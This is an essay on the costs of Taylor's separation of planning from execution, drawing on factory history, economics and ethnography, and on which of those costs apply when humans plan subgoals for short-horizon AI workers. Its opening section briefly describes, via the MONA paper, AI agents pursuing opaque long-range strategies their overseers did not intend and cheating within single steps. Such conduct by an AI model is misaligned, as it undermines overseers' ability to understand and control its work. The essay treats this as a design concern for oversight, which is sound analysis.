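# Taylorism's separation of planning from execution: its costs, and which of them apply when humans plan for AI workers

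## What Taylor separated, and what factories adopted

Scientific management, or Taylorism, is a system for running factories that the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1856–1915) developed largely at two Pennsylvania steel companies in the late nineteenth century. Managers study each job, set one method for it and plan the work in advance, so workers no longer decide what to do or how to do it. This separation of planning from execution made Taylor famous, and people have criticized it ever since. Later systems returned some of the planning to the people doing the work. These include lean production, which grew out of Toyota's factories, and mission command, in which officers state a purpose and let their subordinates choose the method. The question now is whether the costs of Taylor's system also arise when people do the planning and AI systems with short horizons do the work.

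In the AI arrangement, a human planner divides a project into subgoals, each with its own test of completion, gives them to AI workers and judges the results. A short-horizon AI worker is a system that its developers have trained or set up to pursue only the current subgoal. The motive is safety. A system that pursues a distant goal over many steps may find a route to it that its overseers neither intended nor understand, and a system that gains nothing from later steps has less reason to look for one. The machine-learning paper *MONA* (2025) makes this argument for agents whose training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how much it helps the rest of the task. Such an agent earns nothing extra from an opaque long-range strategy, and following one would probably reduce its reward. It can still cheat within a single step, which *MONA* treats as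 the easier problem. The overseer does the long-range planning, roughly as Taylor wanted managers to do.

The separation has information costs when knowledge doesn't reach the planner in time, however willing the worker is. It also has motivation costs, because it changes how hard, how honestly or how willingly people work.

### From the foreman to the planning department

The fullest description of the system is in Taylor's *Shop Management* (1911), which he first read as a paper to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1903. He began with the foreman of an ordinary machine shop, who laid out the work for everybody, saw that each piece reached the right machine in the right order, made sure the machinist knew what to do with it, watched quality and speed, looked a month or so ahead to find orders or workers, kept discipline, adjusted wages, set piece prices and supervised the timekeeping.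 No foreman could do all of this, so his assistants (the gang bosses) and the machinists settled most of it as they saw fit. Taylor listed nine qualities the job required, including brains, tact and good health, and thought that a man with five of them was hard to find and one with six or more almost impossible. He therefore proposed dividing the job into parts that ordinary men could do.

The machinists also did a good deal of planning. They learned their methods by word of mouth and by watching each other, and management knew little about them. Taylor (1911) admitted in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that when he was a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, the men under him together knew at least ten times as much as he did. The best ordinary managers accepted this, asked the workmen to work out how to do the job, and paid them extra for doing so. Taylor wanted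 managers to collect the workmen's knowledge instead, tabulate it, and reduce it to rules and formulae.

Taylor assigned all this to a planning department with seventeen functions. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," he wrote. The department's clerks analysed orders, timed hand and machine work, kept running balances of materials and of the hours of work ahead of each class of machine, told the sales office what delivery dates to promise, and calculated costs and pay. They also hired and disciplined workers, maintained the standards and oversaw improvements to the system. The Bethlehem steel works ran a machine shop more than a quarter of a mile long from a single planning room. In theory, the works could run for a month without the manager.

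### One forging through the shop

Take a steel forging that has to go on a lathe, in a shop run exactly as Taylor prescribed. The machinist answers to eight "functional" bosses in place of one foreman, four of them in the planning room and four on the floor. The route clerk has already fixed the path of the forging from machine to machine, and his daily list gives its place in the queue. Management plans every man's work at least a day ahead. The instruction card clerk then fills in a card, which in Taylor's description covered:

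- the drawings to consult, the piece number, and the order to which the cost belonged;
- any special jigs, fixtures or tools;
- where to start each cut, how deep to make it, and how many cuts to take;
- the speed of the machine and the feed of the tool for each cut;
- the time allowed for each operation;
- the piece rate or premium for finishing within that time;
- where necessary, the name of the man who would give further directions.

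The times for handwork came from stopwatch studies, and the speeds and feeds from slide rules that condensed Taylor's long research on cutting metal.

On the floor, the gang boss has the forging, its jigs and its drawings ready before the machinist finishes the previous piece, and shows him how to set it in the lathe. The speed boss then checks that the machinist uses the tool, depth and speed on the card, and sometimes does the job himself to show that it can be done in the set time. An inspector is responsible for quality and a repair boss for the condition of the lathe. When the piece is finished, the machinist fills in a time card for the time and cost clerk. If he omits anything the planning room requires, the clerks return the card and hold back his pay entry until he corrects it. The eighth boss, the shop disciplinarian, deals with lateness, impudence and repeated failure.

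So most information from the lathe went up to management on forms that the planners had designed, but there were other channels. The instruction card foreman had to find the right man to clear up any difficulty in carrying out a card, and Taylor expected the time-study men to consult the gang bosses often. Higher up, he applied what he called the exception principle: the manager received only condensed reports, in which an assistant had marked the especially good and especially bad departures from past averages or standards. This reduced the manager's reading, but an exception reached him only if it showed up in a figure that someone already recorded.

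Pay gave the machinist a reason to follow the card. A man who completed his task in the time allowed earned 30 to 100 per cent more than ordinary wages. Under the version that Taylor's colleague Henry Gantt devised at Bethlehem, a man who missed the target still received his normal day's pay and lost only the bonus. Taylor's own "differential rate" was harsher because it paid him a lower price for every piece he had made.

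Much of the gain seems to have come from the pay, judging by the figures for one actual forging. For several years Midvale's machinists had turned four or five of a standard forging a day, at 50 cents each. Taylor timed the elementary operations, decided that ten a day was possible, and in 1884 offered 35 cents apiece to anyone who made ten and 25 cents apiece to anyone who made fewer. A man who made ten earned $3.50 a day, up from $2.50 for five, and the cost of a forging, including machine time, fell from $1.17 to 69 cents. Taylor credited part of this to better management of small details but most of it to the differential rate. In 1893 the works removed the differential by mistake and paid a flat 25 cents, and output dropped to between six and eight a day. He called this the best possible demonstration of his rate, though it was also a pay cut for anyone who had been making ten. Either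 way, output fell because of the pay, since the machinists still knew how to make ten a day.

Taylor also kept tasks short, again mainly to motivate workers. He thought many men could not look far ahead but would work hard to earn a definite sum in a definite number of minutes. He reported at least 33 per cent more output from the same men, methods and machines after he split the turning of steel tyres for railway wheels into several small operations, each with its own time and price. Short horizons for an AI worker serve to restrain scheming instead, and that purpose may call for subgoals of a different size.

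### Taylor's reasons, and his reply on initiative

Taylor's chief argument was that in almost every trade, the science behind each act is so extensive that the man best suited to doing the work cannot understand it, because he lacks the education or the ability. His strong case was metal cutting, where the right speed and feed depended on twelve variables and a mathematician would have needed hours to work them out by hand. Yet Taylor's own slide rule gave the answer in under half a minute, and he reported that machinists who knew no mathematics used it every day. This weakens his argument, because if planners can build the science into a tool, a worker's inability to discover it does not settle who should choose the speed and feed at the lathe.

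Taylor also had a more practical reason for separating planning from execution. The records for an ordinary machine shop filled thousands of pages, and even a man who could use them could not work at his machine and at a desk at the same time. He added that planning work and carrying it out usually require different types of men.

Taylor also wrote that with standard tools, detailed cards and four bosses on hand to help, a shop could save on wages by using "comparatively cheap men even on complicated work." Among the men on the bonus system at Bethlehem, about 95 per cent of those on the roughing machines, which take the first heavy cuts, were handymen trained up from labourers, as were about 25 per cent of those on the finishing machines. Manufacturers worried about the salaries of the planning room's clerks. Taylor answered that, apart from time study and a few minor functions, somebody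 had to do all the same tasks under the old system too, usually a workman taken away from the job he was good at.

Taylor knew the objection that this would turn a workman into an automaton, and he reported that men new to the system often complained that they were not allowed to think or move without interference. He replied by comparing the workman to a surgeon in training. Senior surgeons, he said, supervise the trainee closely for years and insist that he use the best instruments in the best way, and afterwards he knows enough to make real additions to his art. Taylor also wanted managers to encourage suggestions, test each one against the existing standard, and adopt any markedly better method throughout the establishment, giving the man who suggested it credit and a cash premium. He thought this drew out more true initiative than leaving each man to decide for himself how to work.

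The suggestion scheme is a serious answer, since it gives a worker's discovery a way back into the plan, but it depends on workers bothering to make suggestions and planners having time to test them. The comparison with a surgeon is weaker, because a surgeon finishes training and then makes his own decisions at the operating table. Taylor's machinist kept receiving instruction cards, and Taylor said explicitly that the machinist was not allowed to use whatever tools and methods he saw fit in his daily work.

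### The pig-iron story

The example that made Taylor's system famous is also the most complete separation of planning from execution in his writing, because the worker did not even decide when to rest. At Bethlehem, a gang of about 75 men carried 92-pound bars of crude iron up a plank into railway cars. Each man loaded about 12.5 long tons a day, but Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. His staff watched the gang for several days, picked out a small, thrifty man whom he called Schmidt, and offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, walk and rest, and by half past five he had loaded 47.5 tons. According to Taylor, he almost never loaded less over the next three years. The science was a rule that a man handling such bars can be under load for only 43 per cent of the day, and Schmidt would have been exhausted before noon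 if he had set his own pace.

Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni checked the story in 1974 against a June 1899 report by James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, the two college graduates who ran the trial. Harada (1977), in *テイラーの「銑鉄運搬作業実験」について* ("On Taylor's pig-iron handling experiment"), reviewed Wrege and Perroni's findings in detail. Company records of 12.8 tons a man support Taylor's starting figure, but much of the rest of his story is inaccurate. The pile held about 10,000 tons, not the 80,000 Taylor reported. The daily task came from a trial in which ten picked men loaded 16 tons at top speed in 14 minutes and wore themselves out. Gillespie and Wolle put a first-class man's full pace at 75 tons a day, then subtracted 40 per cent for rest and delays to get 45.

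No one selected Schmidt scientifically, either. The first ten men refused piecework, and the company dismissed them. Seven men from another gang then volunteered, five turned up, and by the second afternoon the gang was in practice one man, Henry Noll, whom Taylor called Schmidt. Noll did load 45.75 tons that day and 55 a few days later. But in the figures Harada reproduced for the first half of June, Noll loaded 68.3 tons on one day and 30.7 on another, which is hard to reconcile with a planned pace. Wrege and Perroni also argued that the prescribed rests never existed, apart from the walk back with empty hands.

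Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, re-examined the episode using almost only primary sources and concluded that the anecdote was erroneous. Some of its vivid detail may not be Taylor's. Wrege and Stotka (1978), in *Cooke Creates a Classic*, found that he had taken much of the text of *Principles* from an unpublished manuscript by his associate Morris Cooke. According to a *Letter to the Editor* on the making of the book, Cooke took the pig-iron story from Taylor's talks and embellished it as a reporter would a dull item.

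Harada was less troubled by all this. He thought that the report and the legend agreed in essentials, since both described a very large task driven through by piece pay and an intensification of labour. That seems right, but the story is still poor support for Taylor's claim that even the crudest work has a science which only the planner can supply. The target came from a sprint and a round deduction, and the man who could meet it emerged through the piece rate and a good deal of attrition. The 1899 report does describe one piece of real planning, which Taylor did not mention. Gillespie and Wolle designed a fitting that let one man hook the loading plank quickly and securely to the side of the car.

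### What the factories took up

Planning rooms and speed bosses were less common in American industry than the two books might suggest. The historian Daniel Nelson (1995) reported in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940* that Taylor's immediate associates introduced scientific management in nearly two hundred American businesses between 1901 and 1915, four-fifths of them factories. Many were textile mills, railway repair shops and car plants, where large quantities of material moved between many workstations and managers wanted fewer hold-ups. Others were small firms whose owners already favoured reform.

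The consultants spent most of their time on machines, tools, materials, schedules, routing and cost records. In a third of the factories, their work caused so much controversy that they never reached time and motion study. Nelson estimates that at least half the employees were onlookers, who perhaps waited less for materials or used different tools but otherwise worked as before. Few firms adopted functional foremanship, and Taylor himself complained that managers who used a little of it felt obliged to apologise. Fewer still tried to replace skilled operatives' expertise with a management system. Improvements in output and cost came overwhelmingly from fewer delays and bottlenecks, better communications and incentive wages, and hardly at all from new ways of doing the work.

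Nelson added that no systematic accounting is possible, and he was working from the records that happened to survive. He attributed the gap to supervisors protecting their authority, money already invested in machinery, which limited what an engineer could change, and consultants on short contracts pursuing quick savings. Later consultants pursued quick savings even more. The firms of Harrington Emerson and Charles Bedaux, which prospered in the 1910s and 1920s, sold mainly time studies and incentive pay.

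Taylorism can therefore mean either the pure system described in the books, in which a planning room sets the depth of every cut, or what consultants left behind in factories, which was mostly scheduling, record-keeping and incentive pay. Any claim about its costs has to specify which. In the factories Nelson described, it was chiefly supervisors who lost discretion, while most skilled men kept their methods, so few of these firms can have lost much by taking control of methods away from workers. The same distinction matters when humans plan for AI workers. A planner who sets only the subgoal and its test leaves the worker much more to decide than Taylor's instruction cards did, while one who also writes out every step comes closer to the system in the books than most of Taylor's own clients did.

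## What the planner does not know

When Taylor admitted that his men together knew ten times as much as he did, he meant it as a reason to collect their knowledge. Later economists and anthropologists took the same kind of fact as a reason to leave decisions with the worker. Their case rests on local knowledge, meaning knowledge of particular circumstances that is held by whoever is on the spot and costly to pass on. It runs as follows:

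1. A good decision about a piece of work depends on particular facts.
2. The worker has those facts and the planner lacks them.
3. Passing them to the planner in time is expensive or impossible.
4. A distant planner therefore decides worse than the worker would.

If the argument is sound, it holds even for a worker, human or AI, who is never lazy or resentful. But each step is true of only some kinds of work.

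### Facts of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against the central planning of whole economies. He conceded that a group of well-chosen experts may hold scientific knowledge best. But he thought people forgot a second kind, the knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, such as a partly idle machine, surplus stock that someone could use when deliveries fail, or a half-empty steamer that a shipper could fill. Such facts can't reach a central office as statistics, because statisticians lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The condensed reports that reached Taylor's manager had the same weakness.

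Hayek argued that these facts matter because conditions change. If events always went as expected, one plan would be enough. So a planner misses little when the job is carrying identical iron bars up a plank, but a good deal more when the hardness of castings or the wear on lathes varies.

Hayek's argument only partly supports the case against Taylor, though. His "man on the spot" is typically a shipper, an estate agent or the manager of a plant who struggles daily to keep costs down. A planning department inside the works is much closer to the lathe than any central board. Hayek also saw that the man on the spot knows too little about what happens elsewhere. In a market, prices make up for this, since people use less tin when its price rises, even if they don't know why it has become scarce. A machinist has no such prices, and he can't see from his lathe that the next machine has three days'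 work waiting, whereas Taylor's clerks could. Hayek's reasoning is therefore a much stronger argument for letting the machinist choose the cut than for letting him choose the order of the jobs. Hayek also accepted that others could use a man's special knowledge in their decisions if he actively cooperated, and a planner can sometimes get that cooperation by asking questions.

### What it costs to pass knowledge on

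*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) restates Hayek's point in terms of the cost of transferring knowledge. Knowledge is specific when that cost is high and general when it is low, with a continuous scale in between. Transfer means that the recipient understands the message well enough to act on it, so buying a physics textbook doesn't count. Prices and quantities are general knowledge, while scientific knowledge is specific because it is slow to teach. The planner's science can therefore be as hard to convey to the worker as the worker's experience is to convey to the planner, unless somebody builds the science into a tool such as Taylor's slide rule.

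They also point out that nobody knows in advance which of a machine's quirks will matter. After a failure, it is often obvious that one sentence about a quirk would have prevented it, and that the sentence would have been easy to send. But to be sure of including it, the worker would have had to pass on every quirk, most of which the planner would never use, so the relevant effort is that of communicating them all. The worker learned them with no extra effort while doing the job. Making quirks easy to record solves only part of this problem, because the planner still has to find the sentence that matters.

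Taylor also lacked some information because his men hid it from him. They had learned that an employer who discovered how fast a job could go would cut the price per piece, so they deliberately worked slowly, which was called soldiering. The machinists at Midvale had agreed among themselves to do what he estimated was about a third of a good day's work, and they drove out newcomers who did more. This was a problem of motivation, though from the planning room it looked like one of information, and the stopwatch was partly a way round it. A worker with no piece rate to protect would have had less reason to hide the facts.

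### What the stopwatch collected

Taylor estimated that each trade had forty, fifty or a hundred ways of doing each act, almost none of them written down. His observers were to time them all and choose the quickest. This method can capture the motions, their order, the tools and the times. It can also produce a comparison across many men, which no single machinist had. It is likely to miss events too rare to happen while the observer is there, and the reason two men work differently, which may be habit or a worn lathe.

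It also misses part of the skill. In *Tacit Knowing*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) began from the fact that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to explain how, and may have an entirely wrong idea of how he does it. Polanyi agreed that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill and help in training, but thought them always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment must still discover the knack of combining them. Any instruction works only if the learner makes an intelligent effort to work out what it leaves out. Attending to the fragments can even spoil the performance, as when a batsman misses the ball because he is looking at his bat.

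He found the same pattern in recognition. Medical students memorize the symptoms of a disease from textbooks, but they can't use this knowledge until they learn to apply it at the bedside. The British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still just one clue among others.

So a skilled man may sincerely give a planner the wrong account of his method, and watching him work reveals only part of it. This limits how much detail anyone can prescribe in a method. It matters much less to who should choose the goal, since I can tell a cyclist where to go without knowing how he stays upright. Polanyi also accepted that an investigator can sometimes recover what the performer can't report. In one set of experiments, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but could not correctly name the syllables,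 which the experimenters knew.

### Instructions at the photocopier

Two anthropologists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto studied what happens when people work from instructions written elsewhere. Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a report she turned into an influential book in 1987, opens by contrasting a European navigator with one from Truk, in the Pacific. The European charts a course and relates every move to it, and if something unexpected happens he changes the plan before he responds. The Trukese navigator starts with an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course.

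Suchman thought that all action, including the European navigator's, is basically like the Trukese navigator's. People use plans to help them think about what to do, and the plans are vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances. She compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the detail because the traveller will also be looking at the ground.

A planner may be unable to write down everything the plan leaves out. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel once asked students to report a short conversation, writing what was said on the left of the page and what the speakers understood by it on the right. He kept demanding more precision until the students gave up and called the task impossible. In Suchman's reading, more time would not have helped them finish, because each explanation created something further to explain.

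Her own case study was of people using a large photocopier with a computerized "expert help system", whose designers had tried to anticipate what users would do. She found that the system was fundamentally limited because it was insensitive to particular circumstances. In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand recounts a related scene that became famous inside Xerox. A 1983 video shows the computational linguist Ronald Kaplan and Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, spending more than an hour and a half at a supposedly user-friendly copier without managing to copy an article.

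The users' failure is useful evidence because they were willing and clever, so motivation can't explain it. But they were new to the machine and knew less about it than its designers did. The comparison of navigators doesn't settle who decides better either, since it doesn't show which of them makes the better voyage. Suchman's work shows that somebody has to interpret a written plan on the spot. This is weaker than the claim that the same person should do the planning.

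### Stories the manuals left out

Xerox's repair technicians come closer to the original argument, because they were skilled workers whose instructions came from a distance. *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 2016; first published in 1996) is an ethnography of their work in the 1980s. Orr took the technicians' three-week course on the 1075 copier before he followed them on their calls. Xerox had designed the 1075 for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but customers ran six or seven times that many, which soon caused faults nobody had anticipated.

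Design engineers and managers wrote the service manuals without involving the field technicians. The manuals contained decision trees that specified which test to do next without explaining why. In a review titled *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, Geiger (2008) notes that only novices used the manuals, except when others turned to them as a last resort. Technicians diagnosed most problems by touch and sound, which are hard to put in writing. They relied on each other for tricks, warnings about errors in the documentation, and above all "war stories" about difficult repairs.

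Brand reproduces one of these. Xerox had introduced a circuit board that no longer burned out when a dicorotron, a part that controls the electrical fields used in copying, short-circuited. Instead, the machine crashed and displayed error code E053. The manual's page for E053 listed components to replace but didn't mention dicorotrons, so a technician could swap parts for hours. The man telling the story had spent four hours on the fault with a colleague. They finally kept the machine running long enough to show a second code, F066, which pointed directly to the dicorotrons.

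Nothing in that story is tacit, because the lesson can be written in one sentence: if E053 keeps coming back, run the machine until F066 appears, then check the dicorotrons. The manual lacked this instruction because its writers had not foreseen how the new board would behave, and the technicians who found out did not help write the manual. This is Jensen and Meckling's problem of foresight, and a company can reduce it by paying someone to collect what technicians learn in the field. Xerox later tried to put its technicians' knowledge into a structured database.

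The technicians did trust some documents, such as the schematic diagrams, which showed how the machine's systems were connected and so helped them reason from a symptom to a cause. They didn't already know many of the facts they needed, but they could find them because they were on site. About half the problems came from customers misusing the machines, and one technician began a call by looking through the bad copies in the wastepaper bin, which showed him that the customer had misreported the fault.

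### Working to rule

In a work-to-rule, a form of industrial action, employees follow every written instruction exactly and do nothing else. This looks like a natural experiment on whether written instructions contain everything a job requires. The tactic works because output falls, which implies that the instructions leave out something the job needs.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), his book on why grand official schemes fail, the political scientist James C. Scott described Parisian taxi drivers who brought the streets to a standstill by obeying the traffic code to the letter. He also described workers at the equipment maker Caterpillar who, during a long dispute, dropped the quicker procedures they had devised and went back to the engineers' official ones. Scott concluded that formal order always depends on informal practices that it doesn't account for and can't create by itself.

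I think the tactic proves less than Scott wanted. Both cases are anecdotes without a measured fall in output, and the workers were trying to hurt somebody. People with a grievance will choose the most obstructive reading of a rule and keep quiet about problems they would normally report, so the slowdown comes from both missing information and withdrawn goodwill. Some rules exist for safety, and workers may usually be faster because they take risks those rules were meant to prevent. A work-to-rule does establish that the written instructions were not enough to produce a normal day's work. A worker who followed them literally and bore no grudge would be a cleaner test.

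The Caterpillar case is also mixed evidence. The workers' procedures were better than the engineers', but an engineer with a stopwatch could presumably have recorded many of them.

### When the planner should decide anyway

Taylor's best reply to this argument is that much local knowledge is wrong. If a trade has fifty ways of doing one thing under the same conditions, most of them are probably inferior to the best, and the men using them don't know it. But finding the best method costs money. William Sellers, the president of Midvale, paid for Taylor's first time studies mainly to reward him for raising output, and expected little of value from them. Such a study is most likely to be worth the money when many people will repeat the operation for years, as with Midvale's standard forging. It is a poor investment when new faults keep appearing, because the written method may be out of date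 before anyone reads it.

There is also a case for central decisions even when the planner knows less. Jensen and Meckling set two costs against each other. Let *d* be the number of levels between the chief executive and whoever makes a given decision. The cost of poor information, *I(d)*, falls as the decision moves down towards the people who know the relevant facts, and reaches its minimum where they are. The cost of conflicting aims, *A(d)*, is zero at the top and rises more and more steeply on the way down, even with the best available controls. The firm wants the level that minimizes *I(d) + A(d)*, which is where the two slopes cancel:

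*I′(d) = −A′(d)*

At the level where the information is best, *I′* is zero but *A′* is still positive, so moving the decision up slightly would lower the total cost. As long as aims conflict, the decision should be made somewhat above the person who knows most, and the firm will make some mistakes from ignorance and others from self-interest. If the aims agree completely, *A* is zero and the person who knows most should decide. Hayek reached roughly this conclusion, and Jensen and Meckling observed that he had assumed people would use their decision rights properly.

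The curves are a way to think about the problem and aren't based on measurements. A machine operator knows the oddities of his machine, but the finance director probably knows best how the firm should borrow, so the relevant knowledge isn't always at the bottom. Better communications can move decisions up or down the hierarchy. Headquarters at Mrs. Fields' Cookies used computers to get detailed, timely information from its shops, then sent them daily and even hourly directions. J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who could then choose stock to suit local tastes.

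The case for short-horizon AI workers rests mainly on the claim that *A(d)* rises steeply for long-range decisions, so the human planner should keep making them despite knowing less about the work. The drawback is the extra *I(d)*, which grows each time the facts change between planning and execution.

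## Why separated planning adapts slowly

When the facts change between planning and execution, the worker meets an exception, which is a case that the plan did not foresee or that he cannot resolve within his instructions. Someone who plans his own work can change the plan on the spot. Under Taylor's separation, the worker has to report the problem to the planner and wait for a new instruction, which takes time even if everyone is willing and competent. The delay therefore comes from having to pass information back and forth, though poor motivation can make it worse.

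### From the lathe to the planning room and back

Suppose a forging has a hard patch that will ruin the tool at the speed on the machinist's card. The card doesn't give a reason for the speed, so if he doesn't notice the patch, he may blame the tool, carry on, and spoil several pieces before an inspector catches them. If he notices and stops (Toyota later gave its workers a cord to pull in this situation), the shop can't use the lathe until somebody responds.

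Next, the report has to reach the planning room. The speed boss may be standing nearby, but he has little authority to change the plan. Taylor insisted that bosses on the floor promptly obey anyone in the planning room, even when convinced they knew a much better way, and get a wrong rule changed afterwards. An internal mail service collected routine messages every half hour. The machinist's time card has room only for what its designers expected, so the planning room may never learn about the hard patch, only that the job took too long.

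The planner then has to work out the cause without seeing the lathe. A hard forging, a badly ground tool and a slow workman would all produce the same late job. He can guess, perhaps wrongly, or send someone to look while other questions pile up. By the time a revised card with a lower speed comes down, the machinist may have moved on to softer metal. The planner may also overcorrect by writing the lower speed into the standard, which would make the shop cut every later forging too slowly because of one hard patch.

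Taylor accepted some of this delay in exchange for predictability. He thought planners needed standard methods to set the time for each job. If a machinist slowed his lathe to save the tool without telling anyone, the job would take longer than planned and disrupt the schedule.

### What the exception principle assumed

Taylor did foresee exceptions. He meant the exception principle to help managers who were swamped by letters and reports and thought they had to initial or stamp each one. An assistant would mark the unusual figures, leaving the manager free to consider policy and study the character of his important men. Taylor also assigned one man in the planning room to rush urgent repairs and replacements for spoiled parts.

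The planning room gets no such relief, since clerks still have to process every card. Even when trouble shows up in a recorded figure, it may be too late to matter. The figure for spoiled forgings, for example, arrives after the machinist has spoiled them. If a fault delays every job, the delay becomes part of the average, so the assistant has nothing to mark.

### When exceptions overload the hierarchy

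Jay Galbraith (1974), in *Organization Design*, explained why the same hierarchy can work in one business and fail in another. He built on Herbert Simon's work on the limits of what people can attend to and work out. Galbraith defined task uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. A task requires more information when products are more varied, labour is more divided and performance standards are higher. As the gap widens, people can settle less in advance and must decide more during the work.

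In Galbraith's account, an organization first coordinates by rules, which save people from consulting each other about the cases they cover. Other cases go up the hierarchy, which works well while there are few of them. As uncertainty grows, managers receive more of these exceptions than they can handle, and their answers come late. The organization can then set targets and let the people below choose how to reach them. A human planner who gives an AI worker a subgoal and a test of completion already coordinates this way, so the planner should receive fewer exceptions than under Taylor's instruction cards.

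If targets aren't enough either, the organization can reduce its need for information by adding slack, such as longer delivery times, or by giving one group everything it needs to finish a whole product. Or it can handle more information by investing in systems that inform managers faster or by letting people in different departments settle things directly. Galbraith pointed out that an organization that does none of this gets slack anyway, because its performance drops.

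### Dividing knowledge between worker and planner

Galbraith's account is verbal, so it doesn't specify when a planner becomes overloaded. The economist Luis Garicano's model in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000) does. Each worker meets one problem per period, and some problems are more common than others. Learning to solve more of them takes effort, and so does finding out who can solve a given problem. A worker therefore solves what he can and passes the rest to a specialist, who spends time on each question whether or not he knows the answer. Garicano showed that a hierarchy is a natural solution, in which production workers learn the most common or easiest problems and specialists handle the rarer or harder ones. Nobody in the model shirks or lies, so a hierarchy can be useful even when everyone is perfectly motivated.

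Let *p* be the share of tasks that the worker can't resolve, and *h* the hours that the planner spends on each of them. A worker who does one task an hour takes up *hp* hours of the planner's time every hour, so one planner can support *n* workers, where

*n = 1 / (hp)*

Suppose each exception takes the planner 6 minutes, so that *h* is 0.1. If 20 per cent of tasks are exceptions, one planner can support 50 workers. If 50 per cent are, the planner can support only 20. If each exception takes 12 minutes because the planner can't see the work, these numbers fall to 25 and 10. A faster worker, such as an AI system, takes up more of the planner's time because it meets more exceptions per hour.

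These are upper limits, because the formula ignores queues. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, exceptions arrive at random and workers get on with other tasks while they wait. With 20 per cent exceptions, a planner with 40 workers takes half an hour on average to return an answer. With 45 workers the average is an hour, and with 49 it is five hours. If the share of exceptions rises from 20 to 25 per cent, the planner with 45 workers receives 67.5 minutes of questions every hour, and the queue grows for as long as the change lasts. So a fairly modest change in the work can overwhelm a planning room that has run smoothly for years.

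One remedy is to teach the worker more, which pays if the problem is common enough. Suppose the planner's time costs $60 an hour and each exception takes six minutes, so that it costs $6 plus whatever the shop loses by waiting. At one task an hour, a fault that occurs once in 100 tasks will interrupt a worker about 20 times in a 2,000-hour year, costing $120 in planner time. Teaching him the answer makes sense if the lesson costs less than that per year. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks costs only $1.20 per worker a year, so it is cheaper for one planner to know the answer than for fifty workers to learn it. More of the knowledge should go to the worker as training gets cheaper, but less as communication does. An instruction card is a very cheap lesson, so Taylor's system should generate few exceptions when the same cases recur.

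The calculation assumes that the worker recognizes an exception when he meets one, and that the planner can find the answer and put it into words, which he can't do when the knowledge is tacit. It also assumes that faults recur. If each fault is different, it is usually better to teach the worker how the machine works, as the schematic diagrams did for Xerox's technicians.

### Firms in changing markets

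Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker, in *The Management of Innovation* (1961), described something like this overload in a study of about twenty British firms, many of which were trying to move into electronics after the Second World War. They contrasted mechanistic and organic systems of management. A mechanistic firm divides the work into precisely defined jobs, sends instructions down the hierarchy, and has people refer problems outside their jobs upwards. In an organic firm, people keep redefining their jobs as the work changes and consult whoever knows the answer, regardless of rank.

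Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic system suited stable conditions, such as those at a rayon mill they visited, and the organic system suited changing technology and markets. When mechanistic firms took on unfamiliar work, managers often brought new problems to the head of the firm, who soon had too many to deal with.

They thought neither system was better in general. Their evidence came mostly from interviews and observation, and concerned managers and engineers much more than machine operators, so it bears only indirectly on Taylor's machinist. They also blamed much of the failure to adapt on internal politics, because people in established departments defended their status against the newcomers from the laboratories. This motivation cost would have slowed these firms even if news had reached senior managers immediately.

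### Two ways to work a coal face

More detailed evidence comes from British coal mining after the war, when output was not keeping up with mechanization and absence averaged 20 per cent. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled how Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock Institute in London, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire. He found small groups working a new seam with very little supervision and swapping jobs and shifts. Miners had worked in much the same way before mechanization. The longwall method, in which a large team works one long face over several shifts, then split the work into single-task jobs and left supervisors to coordinate them.

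Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, argued that the longwall method had destroyed the small groups on which output and safety depended. The new seam wasn't enough to prove this, because the technology there had changed along with the organization, with better roof control making a shorter face possible.

*Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised extract from a 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, came closer to a controlled comparison. The two longwalls it compared were in the same seam at neighbouring pits and used the same cutting technology and three-shift cycle. One shift undercut the coal and blasted it loose, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and the third moved the conveyor and roof supports forward. On the conventional face, 14 groups each had one main task and separate pay. On the composite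 face, the men formed a single team that shared its pay equally. They arranged their own rotation of tasks and shifts, and when they finished one task they went straight on to the next.

| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the team | 38 | 41 |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles ahead of schedule | 0% | 22% |
| Weeks run before losing a cycle | 12 | 65 |
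| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67%, or 78% allowing for poorer haulage | 95% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |

On the conventional face, a group that finished early could not start the next task, because that task belonged to another group. When the fillers left coal behind, as they usually did, only management could respond, by paying the next group to clear it and sending in extra men. About a third of all face time went on work outside the cycle, most of which one group had created for another. First-line supervisors spent their days dealing with breakdowns and bargaining over a price list of 170 items, compared with seven items on the composite face. The lowest official responsible for the whole cycle was three ranks above the men at the face. Night-shift supervisors took men off repairs to help faces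 that were behind, which caused more breakdowns later.

Managers nevertheless considered the seam "very normal and well established", and at first they did not believe the team's organization could be at fault. Taylor's exception principle would not have helped them, because their averages already included the lateness.

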